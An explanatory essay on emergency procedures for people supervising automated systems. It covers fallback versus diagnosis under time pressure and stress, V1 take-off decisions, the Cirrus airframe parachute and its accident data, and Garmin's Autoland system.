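# Simple and complex emergency procedures for people supervising automated systems

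## What an emergency procedure demands when time is short

An emergency procedure is a set of actions that designers, operators or regulators choose in advance for when something goes wrong. Some procedures are several pages long, and others take a single hand movement. Airline pilots do the first steps of many emergency procedures from memory (the "memory items"), then read a written or electronic checklist while they handle the problem. Surgical teams and reactor operators have their own emergency procedures, and people who oversee automated cars or software agents increasingly need them.

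When only seconds or minutes remain, the person in charge can apply a fallback procedure, which is a response fixed in advance that brings the system to an acceptably safe state without first finding the cause of the problem. They can also work through a longer procedure, which often includes some diagnosis (working out what has failed), or use situational judgement to choose an action for the particular case. The best choice depends on how much time is left, how much harm a wrong action could do, and whether the fallback is safe where it is used. It also depends on the state of the person, and people who supervise automated systems tend to enter an emergency badly prepared.

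### The supervisor's position

The classic explanation comes from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about process plants but includes some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge observed that designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who must watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

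Vigilance experiments from around 1950 showed that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Operators therefore need an alarm to alert them to faults, and somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Some managers made operators keep a log to force them to look at the display, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault. A controller that keeps correcting for a slow leak will hold the reading steady until it can correct no further, and by the time the operator sees anything odd, much of the time available to respond has gone.

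Takeover, the passage of control from the automated system to a person, is even harder. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and oscillates around the target. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may now control the plant like a beginner. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, and classroom teaching does little to replace it. The operator also needs to know what the process is doing at that moment. Operators of manual plants would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to work this out, but a supervisor who gets control back without warning doesn't have that time. Something is usually wrong when control returns, and the situation calls for unusual actions, so the person needs to be more skilled and less busy than average when the opposite is likely.

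Bainbridge's five-page paper argues from other people's studies and her own knowledge of plants and reports no new experiment, but its argument has held up. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, revisited it with case studies from three fields to find where the ironies persist. Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, reviewed 52 papers from the journal *Human Factors* and found the same pattern, in which people come to rely on a system that works, lose their knowledge of the process through inactivity, and then struggle when the system fails.

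Her remedies depended on how fast things go wrong. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine should shut itself down. Where the process can wait several minutes, a person can work out what is happening and shut it down by hand. Some failures run their course within a few seconds and give no warning. These need a reliable automatic response, and if nobody can provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. Other failures leave a person time to act but not to think. For these, she suggested that operators might "buy time" with overlearned manual responses, provided that they practice often on a high-fidelity simulator and that the possible failures are understood well enough to be sure the responses cover every category of them.

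She did not think written procedures were enough, because no set of procedures covers every situation. Operators are trained to follow instructions, even though they are employed because someone has to think when the instructions don't cover what is happening.

### Four senses of "simple"

A response that people can overlearn has to be simple, but the word covers at least four properties.

- Few steps: the person has little to remember and little to do.
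- Few branches: the next step does not depend on the answer to a question along the way.
- No diagnosis: the person can begin and finish without knowing what has failed.
- A clear trigger: an observable sign or limit, such as a height, a speed or an alarm, fixes the moment at which the procedure must begin.

A procedure can have one of these properties and lack another. "Shut down the failed engine" is a single step with no branches, but it depends on knowing which engine has failed. A forty-line checklist that a crew reads from top to bottom is long but may need no diagnosis. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, give an example from firefighting, which is to get out if the roof is about to collapse. This rule has one step and no branches, and nobody needs to know what weakened the roof. The difficulty is recognising that the roof is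 about to collapse, which only an experienced officer can do, so memorising the rule does little to help a novice.

How a designer simplifies an emergency procedure matters because stress does not impair movement and thought equally. Removing steps saves seconds of movement, while removing branches and diagnosis reduces how much the supervisor has to think. A clear trigger also spares the supervisor from having to decide whether there is an emergency, which someone who has watched the system work normally for years may be slow to do.

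### What acute stress does to a trained person

The fullest treatment for aviation is *Effects of Acute Stress on Aircrew Performance* (Dismukes, Goldsmith and Kochan, 2015), a review written for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and published by NASA. It uses "stress" in a narrow sense, distinguishing the demands of a situation from the anxiety they can cause. A demanding situation at first mobilises a person and may even improve performance. Anxiety sets in when the situation becomes threatening and the person is unsure of being able to manage it, and this anxiety harms performance.

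Part of the harm from stress is to attention. According to the theory the reviewers favour, two brain systems compete to direct attention, one serving the person's current goals and the other responding to whatever is loud, sudden or threatening. Anxiety shifts the balance towards the second system. An alarm can more easily distract a stressed pilot from a crucial task, and the pilot has more trouble moving between tasks in an orderly way. But if the threat is central to the task, concentration may sharpen.

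Stress also impairs working memory, the small store a person uses to hold a telephone number long enough to dial it, or to add up several figures. Anxious thoughts take up room there, so sums that are normally easy become difficult, and the person finds it harder to keep an up-to-date picture of the whole situation. In laboratory studies, stress makes people more likely to forget an action they meant to do a little later, which is a concern for designers of long checklists.

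Well-practised skills hold up better because they draw less on either resource. Dismukes and his co-authors give the example of engine failure, which airline pilots rehearse regularly in the simulator and handle fairly reliably in flight. Pilots also rehearse the immediate response to an engine fire and can expect to get it right. But what to do next depends on position, fuel, weather and many other factors. Nobody has rehearsed that particular combination, so the crew must reason it out with whatever mental capacity they have left.

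The same researchers found 212 errors by flight crews in the official reports on 12 airline accidents. The largest category, with 50 errors, was failure to understand or correctly assess the situation. Poor management of competing tasks and accidental omission of required actions accounted for 36 each, and communication for 30. Only 16 were poor decisions or choices of action, and only 10 were failures in physically carrying out an action. A procedure that starts with a diagnosis therefore demands the most from crews in assessing the situation, where these crews made the most errors.

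These counts need careful interpretation because the researchers chose the accidents for variety and could not separate the effects of stress from those of workload, time pressure, uncertainty or lack of practice. They considered this tolerable, since crews in an emergency face all of these at once. Accident reports also don't tally what crews got right, so the counts show the share of each type of error but not the rate at which crews made it. *Flight Crew Errors in Challenging and Stressful Situations* (Dismukes, Kochan and Goldsmith, 2018) republishes the accident analysis as a journal article and notes that few studies of acute stress had looked at skilled performers. Most of the experimental evidence still comes from simple laboratory tasks.

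Startle and surprise often occur together at the start of an emergency. Startle is the involuntary stress reaction to a sudden, intense or threatening event, and surprise is the mismatch between what a person expected and what they observe. Each can also occur without the other. For example, a loud bang can startle a pilot who understands what has happened, and a pilot can be surprised by a puzzling instrument reading but remain calm. Experimenters have induced both reactions in flight simulators.

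Dismukes and his colleagues argue that designers write procedures as though a pilot in an emergency will think as well as one sitting safely on the ground. The remedies they propose include aids for keeping one's place in a checklist. They also want crews to stay flexible enough to abandon a procedure that no longer fits, which is in tension with the case for drilling a fixed response until it needs no thought.

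### The time budget

The time budget is the time between the first sign of trouble and the last moment at which action can still help. Five things spend it, and they have to fit inside it together:

*noticing + diagnosing + choosing + acting + system response ≤ time budget*

The time a machine takes to respond is easy to forget. An action helps only once the machine has responded, and engines need time to build up thrust and ships need time to turn.

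Suppose a supervisor has 15 seconds (the figures here are invented). Noticing the problem takes 4, carrying out the action takes 3, and the machine needs 4 to respond. That leaves 4 seconds to find out what has failed and decide what to do. A calm person who knows the system might manage, but someone whose working memory is taken up by anxiety very probably won't. A fallback procedure removes the diagnosis and most of the decision, so the same emergency takes 11 seconds, and a clear trigger may also shorten the time needed to notice the problem. Automation lengthens that time, for the reasons Bainbridge gave. Researchers have measured this effect in the seconds drivers need to take back control of an automated car.

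The sum slightly overstates the time needed when two people can share the work, with one flying the aircraft while the other looks for the fault. It also treats the time available as fixed, but the right early action can extend it. A pilot who climbs, or a driver who slows down, gains time for the diagnosis. This is what Bainbridge meant by buying time, so a fixed response and a careful diagnosis can be successive stages of one emergency.

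### Recognition, short rules and trust in intuition

Some researchers would object that experts do not need time to choose. In 1985 Gary Klein, an American research psychologist, and his colleagues studied how people decide when they cannot stop to deliberate. They interviewed 26 fire officers, with an average of 23 years' experience, about 32 difficult incidents, and identified 156 points at which the officer could have acted differently. The officers estimated that 132 of these decisions took less than a minute. The officer compared options at 18 points and had to devise one at 11. At the other 127, just over 80 per cent of the total, the officer recognised a familiar kind of situation and did what it called for without considering an alternative. Klein calls this recognition-primed decision making.

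In one story from the interviews, an officer led his crew into a burning house and directed water at what seemed to be the seat of the fire, near the back. The water had less effect than it should have, and the house was becoming intensely hot and, oddly, very quiet. He had no idea what was going on, and he ordered everyone out. Within a minute the floor collapsed, because the real fire was in the basement. The officer relied on both intuition and procedure. He never diagnosed the fire, but his experience let him notice that the pattern was wrong, and he then used the oldest fallback in his trade, which is to withdraw.

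The study is limited evidence that experts decide well. Klein and colleagues examined how the officers decided, not whether they decided correctly, and they came across errors of judgement in some of the incidents. The accounts rest on memory, and the team did not formally check whether two coders would classify the same decision in the same way. Fast recognition also depends on having met a similar situation before. One fire in the sample, at an oil pumping station, burned for almost a week and was unlike anything the local officers had dealt with. All nine of the decisions that took longer than five minutes came from that fire, and at 12 of its 22 decision points the officers were comparing options or devising them from scratch.

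Gerd Gigerenzer, a German psychologist, has argued for another quick method, the "fast-and-frugal" rule, which asks a few questions in a fixed order and stops at the first decisive answer. In one such rule for hospitals, a patient with suspected heart trouble goes straight to coronary care if the electrocardiogram shows a certain anomaly. If not, the doctor checks whether chest pain is the main complaint, and then checks a short list of other signs. The doctor ignores everything else. Unlike the knowledge Klein's officers carried in their heads, such a rule fits on a card, and a newcomer can use it.

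The drawback of these rules is a fixed pattern of mistakes. *A Signal-Detection Analysis of Fast-and-Frugal Trees* (Luan, Schooler and Gigerenzer, 2011) analyses them with signal-detection theory, the standard way to study the trade-off between misses and false alarms. A rule that sends people to coronary care at the first suspicious sign will miss few heart attacks but fill many beds needlessly. If the early exits lead to the ordinary ward instead, the rule will miss more heart attacks and fill fewer beds needlessly. The designer of an emergency trigger faces the same choice and has to make it long before the emergency, considering the consequences of both errors.

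Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgement goes wrong, yet he and Klein spent several years looking for where they disagreed and found little disagreement. Their paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, and the person must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with rapid and unambiguous feedback. Nurses meet both conditions when they sense that a newborn is developing an infection before the blood test confirms it. People who pick individual shares do not, because there are no valid cues for them to learn.

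Their paper makes two further points that matter for emergencies. Confidence is a poor guide, since a wrong intuition feels just like a right one. And a professional can be excellent at one task and unskilled at a closely related one, without being able to tell where their skill ends. They also cite a review of 136 studies comparing human judgement with formulas, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine. The formula did better in 63, the human in 8, and neither in 65. Most of these studies involved unhurried predictions, such as how a student will do at college, so they are weak evidence about decisions in a cockpit. Their more relevant observation is that formulas also do better in highly predictable settings, where a person's only disadvantage is an occasional lapse of attention.

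Engineered systems are usually regular enough to meet one of the two conditions, because engines and reactors obey physics and their failures leave signs that somebody could in principle learn. But people who rarely intervene don't get enough practice to meet the other. An officer in a busy fire department sees fires constantly and finds out within minutes whether the water worked. The supervisor of a reliable automated system may go years without a real failure, and the more reliable the system, the less he or she learns from it. Kahneman and Klein add that people become more passive and less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge.

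Bainbridge pointed out that simulators can supply the missing practice only for failures that somebody has thought of. A supervisor's intuition is therefore most trustworthy in rehearsed emergencies, and nearly all of those already have a set procedure. Klein's team had trouble telling intuition from rule-following when they coded their interviews, because an officer who matches a case to a familiar type and an officer who follows a rule both see a sign and act on it. A fallback that needs no diagnosis is most useful in an unrehearsed emergency, because the supervisor has neither a practised response nor the experience to recognise what is wrong.

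### A decision rule

A little arithmetic makes the trade-off visible. What follows is an illustration, with invented losses on an arbitrary scale. Let *p* be the chance that the person reaches the correct diagnosis in time. If they do, they take the right tailored action and suffer loss *R*. If they get it wrong, or get it right too late, they suffer the larger loss *W*. The fallback costs *F* whatever the cause of the trouble. On average the fallback does better when

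*F < p × R + (1 − p) × W*

or, after rearranging, when *p* is below *(W − F) / (W − R)*.

Suppose the fallback leads to a loss of 10, the right action to no loss and the wrong action to a loss of 100. The fallback is then the better choice whenever *p*, the probability of diagnosing the fault correctly, is under 0.9. Even a supervisor who would be correct four times out of five should use it. This threshold depends heavily on the loss from a wrong action, falling to 0.5 if that loss is only 20 and rising to 0.99 if it is 1,000.

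*p* falls when the supervisor has less time, is under stress, has a crowded working memory or has an outdated picture of the system. The supervisor can't measure *p* during an emergency, and feeling sure is an unreliable substitute, according to Kahneman and Klein. Designers therefore have reason to do this calculation beforehand, with figures from simulators, and give the supervisor the result as a procedure.

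So far we have assumed that the fallback always causes the same modest loss. Real fallbacks sometimes go badly, for example when a car stops dead in a fast lane. Let *q* be the chance that the fallback is dangerous in the current situation. Its average loss is 10 × (1 − *q*) plus *q* times the loss when it goes badly. The table gives the value of *p* below which the fallback is still the better choice.

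| Chance that the fallback is dangerous (*q*) | A bad fallback costs 100, as much as a wrong action | A bad fallback costs 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | the fallback never wins |

When the fallback carries a one-in-ten risk, most supervisors do better to use it than to diagnose the problem. At a one-in-four risk with the higher loss, even a person who diagnoses correctly only half the time would do better to try to diagnose it. The relevant *q* is the one for the place and moment of use rather than an average over all driving, because a fallback that is safe in 99 per cent of all driving may be dangerous in most tunnels.

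The model leaves out false alarms. If the trigger fires when nothing is wrong, using the fallback causes a loss of 10, while doing nothing would have caused a loss of 0. Frequent losses of this kind will teach people to hesitate. The model also treats the choice as final, although a good fallback often leaves time for a diagnosis afterwards. A lower value of *F* would account for that advantage.

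### V1: a judgement made before the take-off

The danger of a fallback changes with circumstances, so the best procedures include a way to tell when it has changed. Airline pilots have one on every take-off. Stopping is an excellent response to an engine failure at low speed with plenty of runway left, but at high speed near the far end, it can put the aircraft off the end of the runway. Somewhere between the two, flying away becomes safer than stopping.

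V1, the take-off decision speed, is the point at which a crew's response to an emergency changes from stopping to continuing. Airbus defines it as the highest speed at which a crew can begin a rejected take-off in an emergency, and also as the lowest speed at which the pilot can continue after an engine failure. The crew can stop on the remaining runway below V1, but above it they continue, climb on the engines they still have and deal with the problem in the air. V1 differs between take-offs, and the crew enter it into the aircraft's flight computer while they prepare the flight. A wet runway lowers V1, and a shorter one can too, according to the aviation magazine AIN (2024).

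The name misleads people. A writer for the Flight Safety Foundation, an independent safety organisation, petitioned the FAA to change it to "takeoff action speed". He cited the *Takeoff Safety Training Aid* (1994), which the FAA produced jointly with the industry and which warns pilots not to treat V1 as the point at which to start deciding. They must have decided by V1, because the calculation assumes that a pilot who is going to stop takes the first action, such as applying the brakes, no later than that speed. A pilot who starts choosing at V1 therefore exceeds the time budget set by the length of the runway.

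V1 is simple for the pilot in nearly every sense. The trigger is a number on a dial, the procedure has one branch, and the crew need not know why the engine failed. Engineers and test pilots dealt with part of the complexity when they certified the aircraft, and the crew dealt with the rest at the gate, when nobody was frightened and there was time to check the figures. Below V1, the crew must still judge whether a particular warning justifies a violent stop.

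The arrangement also depends on accurate inputs. If the runway is more slippery than the crew assumed, or they typed in the wrong weight, the number will be wrong but will look no different from a correct one. And the rule to continue after V1 works only if the aircraft can still fly. If the crew have reason to think it can't, continuing is no longer a safe fallback, and they have to rely on situational judgement again, with only a second or two to decide.

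## The aircraft parachute and the automatic landing button

An airline crew uses the speed V1 to decide in advance what to do if an engine fails. The pilot of a small aircraft can use height to make much the same decision, if the aircraft has a parachute large enough to lower it to the ground. Cirrus, an American manufacturer, fits one to every aircraft it sells and calls it the Cirrus Airframe Parachute System, or CAPS. Using it is close to a pure fallback procedure, because the pilot pulls one handle and then has no control over where the aircraft goes.

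### From the handle to the ground

Cirrus Aircraft's *Guide to the Cirrus Airframe Parachute System (CAPS)* (2013) describes how to deploy the parachute. A red handle is in the ceiling between the front seats. The pilot removes its cover and pulls straight down with both hands, using about 45 pounds (20 kg) of force. This fires a rocket from behind the baggage compartment. The rocket pulls out the packed parachute and stretches its lines in under two seconds. A sliding ring keeps the canopy partly closed until the aircraft has slowed enough for the canopy to open without overloading.

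As the canopy starts to fill, the nose pitches up and then drops. The aircraft hangs nose-down until a timed cutter releases the rear harness, which lets the tail fall and brings the aircraft level. It then descends at a little under 1,700 feet per minute, or about 17 knots, and hits the ground as hard as if it had been dropped from 13 feet. The seats, landing gear and airframe absorb much of the impact.

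All of this uses up height, and more of it if the aircraft is already falling. The guide gives these figures from tests:

| Model | Highest speed demonstrated | Height lost from level flight | Height lost from a one-turn spin |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR20, first and second generation | 135 knots | 400 ft | 920 ft |
| SR20, third generation; SR22 and SR22T before the fifth | 133 knots | 400 ft | 920 ft |
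| SR22 and SR22T, fifth generation | 140 knots | 561 ft | 1,081 ft |

Cirrus has shown that the system works in these conditions. Pilots have survived outside them, including two who pulled at 187 knots, but the parachute failed for another who pulled at about 270. The figures for height loss in the fifth generation also differ. Cirrus Design's *General Deployment Information*, from the handbook for the heavier SR22, still gives less than 400 feet from level flight, while the guide gives 561, so a cautious pilot would plan on the larger figure. The handbook sets no minimum height but advises pulling at 2,000 feet or above where circumstances allow. In a spin the pilot must pull immediately at any height, because Cirrus never certified the aircraft for any other method of recovery.

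### From last resort to "pull early, pull often"

Pilots did not always use the parachute. In October 2006, a Cirrus carrying a couple and their three children stalled in icing conditions over Arizona. It spun through 14 turns in 45 seconds before it hit the ground, and the pilot never touched the parachute handle.

Cirrus's own guidance to its customers was part of the trouble. Cirrus Design's *CAPS Deployment*, a page from an SR22 handbook, reserves the parachute for emergencies in which any other response would expose the occupants to serious injury. A pilot who takes this literally has to consider and reject every other response before pulling the handle. This turns a one-step procedure into a long series of judgements when the pilot is least able to make them.

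In 2012 Cirrus and its owners' association, COPA, rewrote the training to present the parachute as a primary safety device. They used the slogan "pull early, pull often", coined some years before by COPA's safety expert, Rick Beach. According to *How Cirrus radically reduced fatal accidents*, published by AOPA, the main association of American private pilots, the company and the owners also set out to applaud pilots who used the parachute, because others had second-guessed them. Instructors taught pilots to include the parachute in the briefing before every take-off and to call out "flaps and CAPS" as they retracted the flaps in the climb, at around 500 feet. The call marks the height at which the parachute becomes usable, and pilots make it while doing something they already do on every flight.

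AVweb's *What The Frederick Crash Reveals About Cirrus Accident Trends* (October 2014) reports that trainees in the simulator had to reach up and pull a real handle instead of just saying that they would. Instructors also taught them to answer the question of whether to pull with "not yet" rather than "no", so that the option stayed open as they lost height.

### What the accident figures support

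The best-known study, *Cirrus Airframe Parachute System and Odds of a Fatal Accident* (Alaziz, Stolfi and Olson, 2017), covers 268 Cirrus accidents and incidents between 2001 and 2016 from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) database. Pilots used the parachute in 57 of them, and 8 of those (14.0 per cent) were fatal. Of the 211 in which pilots did not use it, 82 (38.9 per cent) were fatal. After adjustment for weather, phase of flight, cause, terrain and the pilot's age, the odds of a fatal accident were 13.1 times higher when the parachute was not used (95 per cent confidence interval 4.5 to 38.3).

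Many people have misread that number, which is a ratio of odds. Odds are the number of fatal accidents divided by the number of non-fatal ones, and when deaths are common, a ratio of odds is much larger than a ratio of risks. Alaziz and colleagues also calculated the ratio of risks, and found that a fatal outcome was about three times as likely without the parachute (2.99, with an interval from 1.54 to 5.79). COPA's public page *Cirrus Airframe Parachute System (CAPS)* still claims that using the parachute makes a person 13 times more likely to survive. In the raw counts, 86 per cent of the accidents with a parachute killed nobody, against 61 per cent of those without, so an accident with no deaths was 1.4 times as likely with the parachute.

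A more careful comparison leaves out accidents in which a parachute could not have helped, such as a collision while taxiing. Kirby (2020), in *Social Acceptance of Increased Usage of the Ballistic Parachute System*, sorted 290 American accidents by whether the aircraft had been at least 500 feet above the ground. In accidents at or above that height, pilots used the parachute 36.8 per cent of the time from 2001 to 2012 and 77.1 per cent from 2013 to August 2018. As a share of all accidents, use rose from 14.7 to 32.3 per cent. At or above 500 feet, 3.9 per cent of accidents were fatal when pilots used the parachute and 63.5 per cent when they did not. Below 500 feet, however, 55.6 per cent were fatal when pilots used it and 25.8 per cent when they did not. The 55.6 per cent figure is based on only eight or nine uses (the paper gives both counts), and pilots who use the parachute that low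 often have no alternatives left.

The fatal accident rate fell over the same years. AVweb's writer put it at 1.6 per 100,000 flight hours in 2012, when the average for small aircraft was about 1.2. Beach's figure for the twelve months to October 2014 was 0.32. The rate later rose, but Kirby's figures still show a drop of over 40 per cent, from 1.5 in 2012 to 0.84 in 2019.

Kirby's counts allow a rough estimate of how much of this improvement the parachute caused. If pilots pulled more often after 2012 but nothing else changed, and the parachute explains the entire gap between 3.9 and 63.5 per cent, the share of all Cirrus accidents that were fatal should have fallen by about 8.5 percentage points. It fell by 12.8, from 34.0 to 21.2 per cent. Even on these generous assumptions, the extra pulls account for only about two-thirds of the improvement, so something else must have caused the rest.

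Several other factors may help explain the improvement. Flying's *Cirrus Owners Focus on Learning* credits standardised flight manuals and courses for new owners alongside the slogan, and better-trained pilots should get into less trouble. 2011 was also an unusually bad year, with 14 fatal Cirrus accidents by AVweb's count and 16 by AOPA's, and such a year tends to be followed by a better one even if nothing changes. The rest of small aviation has improved too. GAJSC's *FlySafe Flyer Summer 2026* (2026), from a joint safety committee of US government and industry, estimates 0.52 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours for the fiscal year to late August.

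The gap between 3.9 and 63.5 per cent probably also overstates the parachute's benefit. A pilot who glides to a runway without damage after an engine failure seldom appears in an accident database, while one who pulls the handle in the same situation usually appears as a survivor. The more readily pilots pull, the more of these survivable emergencies are counted in the parachute's favour. Some critics have also argued that having a parachute leads pilots to fly at night and in bad weather when they otherwise would not, and AOPA concedes that nobody can prove or disprove this. The parachute still probably makes a substantial difference, since selection alone could not easily produce a gap that large, but these problems mean that nobody knows how many lives the change in training saved.

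COPA's log of activations, *CAPS Event #177* (2026), runs to 25 August 2026 and classes 151 of its 177 events as saves. Cirrus claims 290 lives saved, according to AFM's *Cirrus Aircraft delivers 691 SR Series and record 106 Vision Jets*. Most of the failures in the log were pulls made too low. Others involved the place or the equipment. In Arizona in 2021, the rocket did not fire, and the pilot landed on a dirt road. In Kansas in April 2026, a gusting wind caught the canopy after touchdown and dragged the aircraft about a mile, but both people on board escaped with minor injuries. Two people died near Manchester in February 2026 when an SR20 came down under its parachute in hills near power lines. COPA lists the reason for that pull as still under investigation.

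### Why pilots wait

*Activation of ballistic airframe parachute* (2026), by France's accident investigators, the BEA, examines why pilots leave a working parachute unused. It covers 95 accidents between January 2015 and August 2022 in which a pilot used a whole-aircraft parachute or could have. Pilots used the parachute in only 21 of them. All but seven of the accidents involved microlights, which are lighter and simpler than a Cirrus. The investigators also interviewed ten pilots who had deployed the parachute and survived, so the study has much more evidence about hesitation that pilots survived than about fatal hesitation.

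One of those pilots lost part of a propeller blade at 8,200 feet. He thought of the parachute immediately. He had mimed pulling it before every flight, and his own rule was to use it below 1,000 feet if he could not control the aircraft or land it. But over the next several minutes he grew less willing to use it. He hoped to save the aircraft, so he looked for a better place to come down, and then a problem with the landing gear distracted him as he descended below 1,000 feet. He finally pulled the parachute at 150 feet, when he saw treetops, and was unhurt.

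His case combines several of the mechanisms the BEA describes. Pulling the handle means accepting an immediate, certain loss, and people will take risks to avoid one. People under stress also tend to stick with their current plan after it has stopped making sense. In most of the cases where pilots lost control, they first tried to regain it, because that is what pilots are trained to do. Many had learned to fly in aircraft without parachutes, and under stress people fall back on what they learned first.

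One accident shows how strong that last effect can be, even when another pilot gives the right advice. In June 2016 an SR22 lost power near Colorado Springs during a flying clinic run by the owners' association. The pilot had 1,289 hours of experience, but only 30 in the type. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*, the safety pilot beside him saw that they could not reach an airfield and told him to use the parachute. The pilot kept looking for somewhere to land and deployed the parachute only at the second request. An analysis of photographs put the aircraft at about 472 feet just after he did so. The canopy opened fully, but the aircraft hit the ground steeply nose-down, before its tail had dropped. The three men escaped with minor injuries. The NTSB also found a fault in the deployment and listed the low height as a contributing factor.

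The BEA concludes that a pilot who has lost control at low height has no time to weigh alternatives, and that an activation rule set beforehand removes the need to. The propeller case shows that such a rule is not always enough, because the pilot had to notice that he had reached 1,000 feet while he was busy. A call-out by a second person or an audible height warning would have been a better trigger than a height he had to remember.

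### An engine failure after take-off

Suppose the engine of an SR22 stops at 700 feet in the climb. Assume, in round numbers, the aircraft glides at 90 knots and travels nine feet forward for each foot it descends. It then loses about 17 feet every second and reaches 500 feet in about 12 seconds. In that time the pilot has to lower the nose to keep flying speed, get over the surprise and choose between landing ahead, turning back to the runway and pulling the parachute handle.

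Landing straight ahead requires no minimum height, but it requires a suitable place to land. Everyone aboard may escape unhurt in a long field, but probably not in a street of houses. Cirrus points out that an aircraft touching down at 60 knots carries 12 times the energy of one descending under its parachute at 17 knots. That comparison is fair if the aircraft hits a wall, but it overstates the danger on open ground, where the aircraft can lose the energy over several hundred feet.

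Turning back is more expensive than it looks. A U-turn leaves the aircraft beside the extended line of the runway, so the pilot has to turn further and then back again to line up, which makes about 270 degrees of turning in all. The radius of a turn is

*r = v² / (g × tan φ)*

where *v* is the speed, *g* is the acceleration of gravity and *φ* is the angle of bank. At 90 knots and 45 degrees of bank the radius is about 720 feet. The banked wing has to produce more lift, which adds about half as much drag again and steepens the descent. With four seconds for the pilot to react, the manoeuvre costs about 790 feet. At a gentler 30 degrees the aircraft sinks more slowly but flies a much wider circle, and the cost rises to about 1,100 feet.

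| Option | Height it needs | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Land ahead | No minimum | Open ground within reach |
| Parachute | 400 to 561 ft from level flight, by model | Speed within limits, tolerable ground and wind below |
| Turn back, 45° bank | About 790 ft, plus the glide to the runway | Precise flying close to the stall |
| Turn back, 30° bank | About 1,100 ft, plus the glide to the runway | A wider circle |

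Extra height does not always make it possible to turn back to the runway. An aircraft that climbs at a shallower angle than it glides gets further beyond gliding range of the runway as it climbs, unless a headwind on take-off has kept it close and becomes a tailwind on the return.

At 700 feet, the pilot has to rule out the turn but can still use the parachute for a few seconds. Nobody can be expected to work this out in the cockpit, and the Cirrus guide reduces the decision to three altitude bands. Below 500 feet (600 in the fifth generation), the pilot lands straight ahead and uses the parachute only if no other option is survivable. From that height to 2,000 feet, the pilot deploys the parachute immediately. Above 2,000 feet, the pilot has time to look for the fault, with the parachute in reserve.

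The height bands replace the decision rule's arithmetic, since the parachute is unreliable near the ground and a diagnosis has a fair chance of success only higher up. Flying schools simplify the bands further. An altimeter normally shows height above sea level, so Southeastern Oklahoma State University's *C.A.P.S Briefing* (2024) converts the bands to altimeter readings for its home airfield. Pilots there land straight ahead below 1,300 feet, pull the parachute between 1,300 and 2,700 feet, and take their time above that.

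The COPA log includes one case in which the pilot followed the rule and another in which the pilot bent it. In April 2026 an SR22 lost all power in its initial climb from Santa Fe. The instructor took control, levelled the wings and pulled the parachute handle at about 500 feet. The aircraft came down among houses with both occupants unhurt. In May 2025 a pilot lost power over Lake Ontario after leaving Toronto and tried to glide back to the airport. He pulled the handle when he saw that he would fall short, and boaters picked him up uninjured. He still pulled in time, but each second of the attempt used height that the parachute might have needed.

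Following a rule this simple will sometimes destroy an aircraft that a calm pilot could have landed. The guide therefore leaves some room for judgement. A pilot within gliding distance of a runway may continue while the landing is assured, but must deploy the parachute by 400 feet (561 feet in the fifth generation) if it no longer is.

### The case for teaching the turn

Most small aircraft have no parachute, so if the engine fails soon after takeoff, the pilot must choose between landing ahead and turning back to the runway. Instructors have traditionally taught pilots never to turn back. A frightened pilot may pull the nose up and tighten the bank during the turn, and a 45-degree bank raises the stalling speed by 19 per cent. An aircraft that stalls in a turn at 400 feet usually enters a spin with no room to recover, which is far worse than a controlled landing in a poor field.

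The argument for teaching the turn back starts from the fact that it works given enough height. David Rogers, an engineer at the US Naval Academy, calculated in *The Possible "Impossible" Turn* (1995) that the best technique is to follow a teardrop-shaped path, banking at about 45 degrees and flying about 5 per cent above the stalling speed. A pilot who has practised this at a safe altitude can measure how much height the aircraft loses, add a margin and brief the result before take-off as the minimum height for turning back. Without that figure, a pilot who has only been told never to turn back may still try it when there are only rooftops ahead. The FAA came to accept part of this argument in its 2018 guidance for flight instructors. It asks them to teach when and how to make a safe turn back, and to train pilots not to attempt one unless height, glide performance and skill allow it.

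Rogers's work is a calculation, and practice at altitude is also unrealistic, because the pilot expects the engine to "fail" and begins the turn at once. A sensible minimum height must therefore allow several seconds for the pilot to react. Flying 5 per cent above the stall speed also leaves almost no margin for a gust or clumsy handling. The case for turning is weaker still in a Cirrus, because the parachute can be used at most of the heights where the turn is marginal. For pilots of other aircraft, a practised turn with a firm minimum height is better than a prohibition they may break under pressure. Below that height, the old advice against turning still applies.

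### Garmin Autoland

A parachute gets the aircraft down quickly but not to any particular place. Garmin, an American maker of aircraft electronics, offers a fallback called Autoland for a different emergency, when the aircraft is working but the pilot can't fly it. The FAA first approved Autoland in 2020, for a single-engine turboprop.

A passenger starts the automatic landing system by pressing one guarded button. The system then selects an airport by comparing distance, runway length, weather, terrain and remaining fuel. It sets the emergency code on the transponder, broadcasts its plans by radio in a synthetic voice, and shows the passengers a map and the time to landing. It flies the approach, lowers the landing gear, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engine. It can also start automatically if the pilot stops responding or the cabin loses pressure. A pilot can retake control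 by pressing the autopilot disconnect. The system cannot follow controllers' instructions, so controllers have to clear other traffic out of its way.

Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, in a twin-engine Beechcraft King Air flying from Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. The system's synthetic voice announced that the pilot was incapacitated, and early news reports repeated this. But the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said both pilots were conscious and able to fly. According to the company, the aircraft suddenly lost cabin pressure, the pilots put on their oxygen masks, and Autoland engaged automatically when the cabin pressure fell too low. The pilots left it on and monitored it until it had landed the aircraft safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver.

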